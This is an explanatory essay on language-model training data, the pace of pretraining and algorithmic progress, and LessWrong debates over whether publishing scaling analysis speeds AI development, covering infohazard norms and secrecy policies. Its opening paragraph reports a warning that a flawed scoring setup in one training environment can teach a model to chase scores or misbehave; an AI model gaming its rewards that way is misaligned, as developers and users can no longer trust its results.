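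Reinforcement learning works best where a program can judge the answer, which is easier for code than for an essay. It also depends on a good pretrained model. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model use it. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a scoring flaw in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways.

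### Pretraining after the lull

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that model loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This might look like a data wall, but he concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning.

Pretraining losses then began to fall about seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The decline was 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, whereas a hard limit on text should have kept losses flat. The measurements use a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so they may not reflect other kinds of text equally well.

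One explanation for both the lull and the drop has little to do with text. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) proposes as the hypothesis to beat that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time and gives no training compute, as Raschka points out, so it can't show how much of the drop came from larger runs.

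### Algorithmic progress and the demand for text

Kaplan credits recent gains more broadly to algorithmic progress, which, in 机器之心's account of his article, has been so fast in recent years that it has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. xAI used about five times that many for Grok 4 in 2025. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

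He has better data than outsiders do, but his company also has a policy position to defend. Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the compute threshold at which safety rules apply to large developers, and capable models trained with less than the current threshold of 10²⁶ operations strengthen its case.

"Algorithmic progress" is also a broad term. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as anything that reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, including better data. Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of data from that of training methods by training small models with every combination of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better model designs and training settings cut it 3.7-fold. The runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations and no reinforcement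 learning, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for a frontier model, so there is no reliable way to tell how much repetition, synthetic text, reinforcement learning and other methods each contributed.

In the forecasts of a shortage, demand for text grows with compute, so better methods can delay the shortage by letting a company stay at the frontier with a smaller run. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. If the largest runs had grown fivefold from Grok 4's in a year, they would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 and needed about 91 trillion tokens.

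A developer loses that advantage if it trains a smaller model on far more text. Patel and Han say that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount. At 100 times Chinchilla's ratio, training with the same 10²⁶ operations would use about 180 trillion tokens, more than half of Epoch's estimated stock.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If model size and training text shrink in proportion, the text needed falls by a factof about 2.4 a year (the square root of six), or 36 over four years. A forecast that assumes fixed methods may still correctly predict when training sets will reach the size of the stock of text, but it will increasingly overestimate the text needed for a given capability.

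## Does public analysis of scaling speed up AI development?

Readers of nostalgebraist's essay disagreed about whether publishing it might speed up AI development. The worry is familiar on LessWrong, where many writers think powerful AI could be catastrophic. They distinguish capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, from alignment research, which tries to make them do what people intend. An analysis of what limits language models can help both kinds of research.

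### Infohazards and attention

People on LessWrong call dangerous knowledge an "infohazard", short for information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a typology of these hazards in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). He defined them as risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to build a bomb. The idea alone may be enough to guide a capable engineer.

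He also described an "attention hazard", in which someone raises the risk by drawing attention to ideas that are already public. A person who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and public discussion can show which ones are promising. This kind of hazard fits nostalgebraist's essay best, because DeepMind had published the formula four months earlier.

The comparison with an attacker is imperfect because AI companies pay people to read papers about training language models, so they were unlikely to overlook one from DeepMind. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because secrecy suggests that the idea is valuable. He didn't try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so his typology isn't enough to decide whether nostalgebraist should have published the essay.

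LessWrong's administrators had already considered which posts might be too dangerous to publish. In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (Pace, 2020), Ben Pace, one of the administrators, explained why he wouldn't delete a post criticising the US government's disease-control agency during the coronavirus outbreak. If someone posted a design for a pathogen that could kill 1% of the world's population, he would take it down and talk to the author, but he thought open criticism of institutions was worth the risk. For AI capabilities, he wrote that the site's engineers had considered features for publishing in stages and that he had thought about ways for people to vet such ideas privately first, but he didn't describe a working system.

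The site had also featured an earlier essay about an AI "overhang", a situation in which progress could be very fast because developers haven't yet used resources they already have. A reader asked why the essay wasn't an infohazard. The person who chose to feature it replied that many machine learning researchers already held this view, so the essay would change few of their minds, and that a good explanation might help people concerned about safety to coordinate. They added that the essay had already spread widely elsewhere, so not featuring it would mostly have kept it from the readers most worried about the risks.

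### The case for restraint

One AI safety writer wants much stricter limits, arguing that researchers should share almost all ideas about AI only in private, with trusted alignment researchers. The writer reasons that a published insight will usually help capabilities more than alignment, because far more people and money go into capabilities. On this view, alignment research must succeed before someone builds a superintelligent system, and how fast it advances in absolute terms doesn't matter.

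The writer rejects the defence that an idea is already public, because ideas can be more or less widely known. If a ship has "85% sailed", the writer argues, nobody should help it get to 87%. Nor does the writer think it helps to call an idea dangerous, because that also tells people the idea is powerful. The writer admits that alignment researchers would find it harder to work without publishing, and that no good system exists for sharing ideas privately, but thinks the present situation is worse.

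This argument depends on who learns something new. Capabilities researchers may outnumber alignment researchers, but they are more likely to have read the original paper. A policy researcher probably learned more from a plain explanation of the Chinchilla result than someone who trains language models for a living did.

Conjecture, a company that worked on alignment, had similar concerns and adopted an internal policy that required staff to label each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could share a private one with named groups, such as another alignment organisation. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as secret. Staff could publish a private project only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed.

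The company justified the short lists with a calculation. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that 30 people all do so is 74% (0.99³⁰). That falls to 21% if each person has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance.

The policy treated new training techniques as hazards, but it also covered published ones. Staff were not to reveal that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a known technique for training models faster, because this could draw more attention to the technique. The rule didn't cover outsiders writing about other companies' papers, but the reasoning extends to an essayist who tells readers that a published scaling law is important. The reasoning applies more strongly the more readers trust the person drawing attention to the technique. An essayist's enthusiasm is weaker evidence that a method works than a laboratory's decision to use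 it, especially when DeepMind has already shown that the method works by training a model.

The company also acknowledged the drawbacks of secrecy. It wrote in its policy that asking many people about a research problem helps a lot, and that most ideas are useful only as "brain food" for others.

### The case for openness

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to start the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), supports publishing what existing models can and can't do. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond to evidence that AI is becoming dangerous. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration.

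He thinks the harm is small partly because progress made now uses up improvements that developers would otherwise make later. For language model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by about half a day later. He also guessed that an extra day will be at least twice as valuable once AI is very powerful, because safety researchers will have more relevant systems to study and politicians will be paying more attention. By these estimates, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now, so the acceleration does no net harm. However, he gave a range of zero to 0.9 days for the later slowdown, and at zero nothing offsets the lost day.

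Christiano also doubts that withholding an idea delays it for long. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's staff had discussed it before training GPT-3.

His argument applies only partly to nostalgebraist's essay. He was mainly defending the publication of test results, and he thought the point about recovering lost time was weaker for research that makes language models more efficient. The essay is partly a forecast, which helps people prepare, and partly advice on how to train a better model. The forecast was also less useful than it seemed in 2022, because it greatly underestimated how far developers could scale and might have led readers to expect a slowdown that didn't happen.

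Openness does make such mistakes easier to find, which is central to the criticism of secrecy in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023). Beren, a researcher who had worked at Conjecture, at first supported secrecy but changed his mind after seeing it in practice. He writes that people often told him about ideas they considered extremely dangerous, but that had been in the machine learning literature for years and had produced mixed results. They hadn't checked because they saw little point in researching an idea they didn't intend to pursue. Claiming to have a dangerous idea also brings status, and nobody can disprove the claim while the idea stays secret.

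The later correction of the Chinchilla constants is a good example of the feedback he has in mind. Besiroglu and colleagues could find DeepMind's errors because the formula and results were public. If nostalgebraist and Epoch's forecasters had kept their calculations private, they might have kept relying on the same faulty numbers.

Beren doesn't reject secrecy altogether. He says a researcher who discovers how to train models 100 times faster generally shouldn't publish it. But he would call an idea infohazardous only if there is strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

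- It advances capabilities by more than the typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- Machine learning researchers don't already know about it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

The Chinchilla formula met the second condition when DeepMind trained the model, and it may also have met the first. nostalgebraist's essay fails the third condition because the formula was already public. It probably also fails the fourth, because estimates of how long scaling can continue help people plan for AI's risks.

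Another alignment researcher objected to this test because ideas that could transform AI may not work on real systems yet, just as early rocket engines would not have improved aeroplanes. It also matters who presents an idea. Random people propose breakthroughs all the time and are ignored, but an idea may spread if it comes from a prominent scientist or someone "unusually good at explaining things in a compelling way". By that standard, nostalgebraist's essay was riskier than most LessWrong posts, given how highly it ranked in the site's review of 2022.

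The same critic suggested asking whether capabilities researchers will discover and publish an idea anyway before AI becomes transformative. If so, it might be best to wait and work on something else, even if the idea has some value for safety. Capabilities researchers had already published the Chinchilla formula, but whether the same reasoning applies to the conclusion that text would run short depends on how soon others would have reached it.

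People discussing Beren's essay also argued about how often one person's contribution makes a difference. Beren thinks that individuals very rarely solve entire fields alone, and that secrecy does damage because it stops many people from building on each other's ideas. Others pointed to Claude Shannon, whose mathematical theory of information seemed to have no close competitors in the 1940s. They contrasted him with the inventors of the transistor, who were working on the same problem as other groups. The shortage of training text looks much more like the transistor, since several people noticed it within months and at least one company had noticed it before.

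### A debate with missing reasons

In one LessWrong exchange, a writer who expected powerful AI soon said that data was not the bottleneck, but kept some of the argument private. A reader who had found nostalgebraist's case for a bottleneck very convincing was puzzled and asked for an explanation.

The writer replied that the field was good at solving this kind of problem, with clever engineering and enormous budgets. The writer added that this explanation might not sound convincing, because part of their confidence came from things it wouldn't be "wise to blab about in public". The examples that seemed safe to share included transcribing all of YouTube, learning more from a small dataset without overfitting, filtering out harmful text, training on images and other media, and spending a few billion dollars on data.

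The prediction was good. Companies and academic researchers have since made progress with most of these approaches, and the expected slowdown hasn't arrived. But the reader couldn't judge the undisclosed reasons, which might have been much stronger than the public ones or added nothing.

Secrecy may have had limited value here. The writer had predicted that at least one large model would make progress on the data problem by the end of the year, then found a paper that seemed to fulfil the prediction and had apparently been online before it. This fits the pattern Beren describes, though it doesn't show that the withheld ideas were also public.

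The exchange also gives some reason to doubt the fear that the essay sped up AI development. The essay persuaded the reader that progress faced an obstacle. An investor or researcher who drew the same conclusion might have become less interested in scaling language models, or might have started looking for ways around the obstacle. It isn't obvious which reaction was more common.

### What the essay could add

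The essay could have sped up AI development only by giving developers something they lacked, such as a new finding, a clearer explanation, a reason to pay attention, or a way to solve the problem.

The main finding was DeepMind's. In March 2022, its researchers had published the formula, the experiments behind it and a warning that larger datasets were needed. According to Epoch, nostalgebraist added the comparison between the formula and the amount of text available. This made the shortage concrete, but the estimate of the supply turned out to be much too low. A developer deciding what to do next could learn more from DeepMind's table of model sizes and token counts than from nostalgebraist's post.

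Developers also did not have to wait for a clear explanation. Two days after the paper appeared, someone announced on Twitter that the era of scaling up datasets had just begun. Another LessWrong writer explained the new scaling law in plain language, and a reader summed up the lesson as a need for both compute and data. On 12 April, DeepMind's own team told a general audience in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) that current models were "not being trained on enough data."

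DeepMind's post even included advice about a competing model, Google's newly released PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that, for the same compute, a model with 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would be the best choice and would cost less to run. If publishing scaling research speeds up AI, this kind of guidance from DeepMind probably contributed far more than an essay about it.

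It is harder to rule out that the essay sped up AI development by drawing attention to the result. Some engineers or investors may have learned about the result from LessWrong, or taken it more seriously after reading nostalgebraist. Companies already training large models had less to gain. According to OODA Loop's *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I*, an excerpt of New York Times reporting, OpenAI had used up the reputable English text on the internet by late 2021. It needed far more for its next model, so its researchers built Whisper, a speech-recognition program, to transcribe YouTube videos. OpenAI was therefore working on the shortage months before DeepMind's paper and nostalgebraist's essay were published.

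The same example shows how public suggestions can come after private work on the same idea. After OpenAI released Whisper, a writer on a paid trial with Epoch estimated how much text it could produce. YouTube had about 2 billion hours of video. If 5% was usable and each minute contained 150 words, transcription would cost just under $2 million and yield about 1.8 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla's training set. A reader replied that the transcripts would contain little of the mathematics, code or technical knowledge that models needed. The estimate was useful, but OpenAI had already thought of the basic idea. Smaller developers may still have learned something from it.

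### Estimates and evidence of influence

Some people on LessWrong believe that their community as a whole has greatly sped up AI. In a 2023 discussion, one participant said it had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Another put the resulting acceleration at around five years. A third had thought people's estimates ranged from 10 to 40 years, but the first participant gave only about a 3% chance that the acceleration was more than a decade.

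Others expected a smaller effect. One argued that video games and other industries would have pushed chip makers to improve their hardware anyway, and that someone would eventually have used it to train large models. Even if the community had given AI research a ten-year head start, they thought a world without the community would reach human-level AI less than four years later, because developers could quickly make the easy improvements. Another participant listed researchers who would have worked on AI regardless, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

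These are personal guesses that can't be tested directly, and most are about the founding of companies. Helping to start a laboratory brings in money and staff for years, so even a large estimate of its effect on AI development is weak evidence about the effect of an essay that explains a published formula.

The essay has one direct link to capabilities research. Muennighoff and colleagues list it among the references in their 2023 paper on training with repeated text, and they hoped their findings would help developers keep scaling. At least some people working on the data shortage therefore knew the essay. But the citation doesn't show that Muennighoff's team got the idea from nostalgebraist or would have started later without the essay. DeepMind's team had already suggested training on several passes over the data as a topic for future work.

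Even if the essay prompted that work, the immediate benefit to leading developers was probably small. Meta's training set for Llama 2 was still a small fraction of the high-quality text available in 2023, so developers with access to the open web had little need to train on the same text more than once. No developer has publicly credited the essay with changing how it trained a model.
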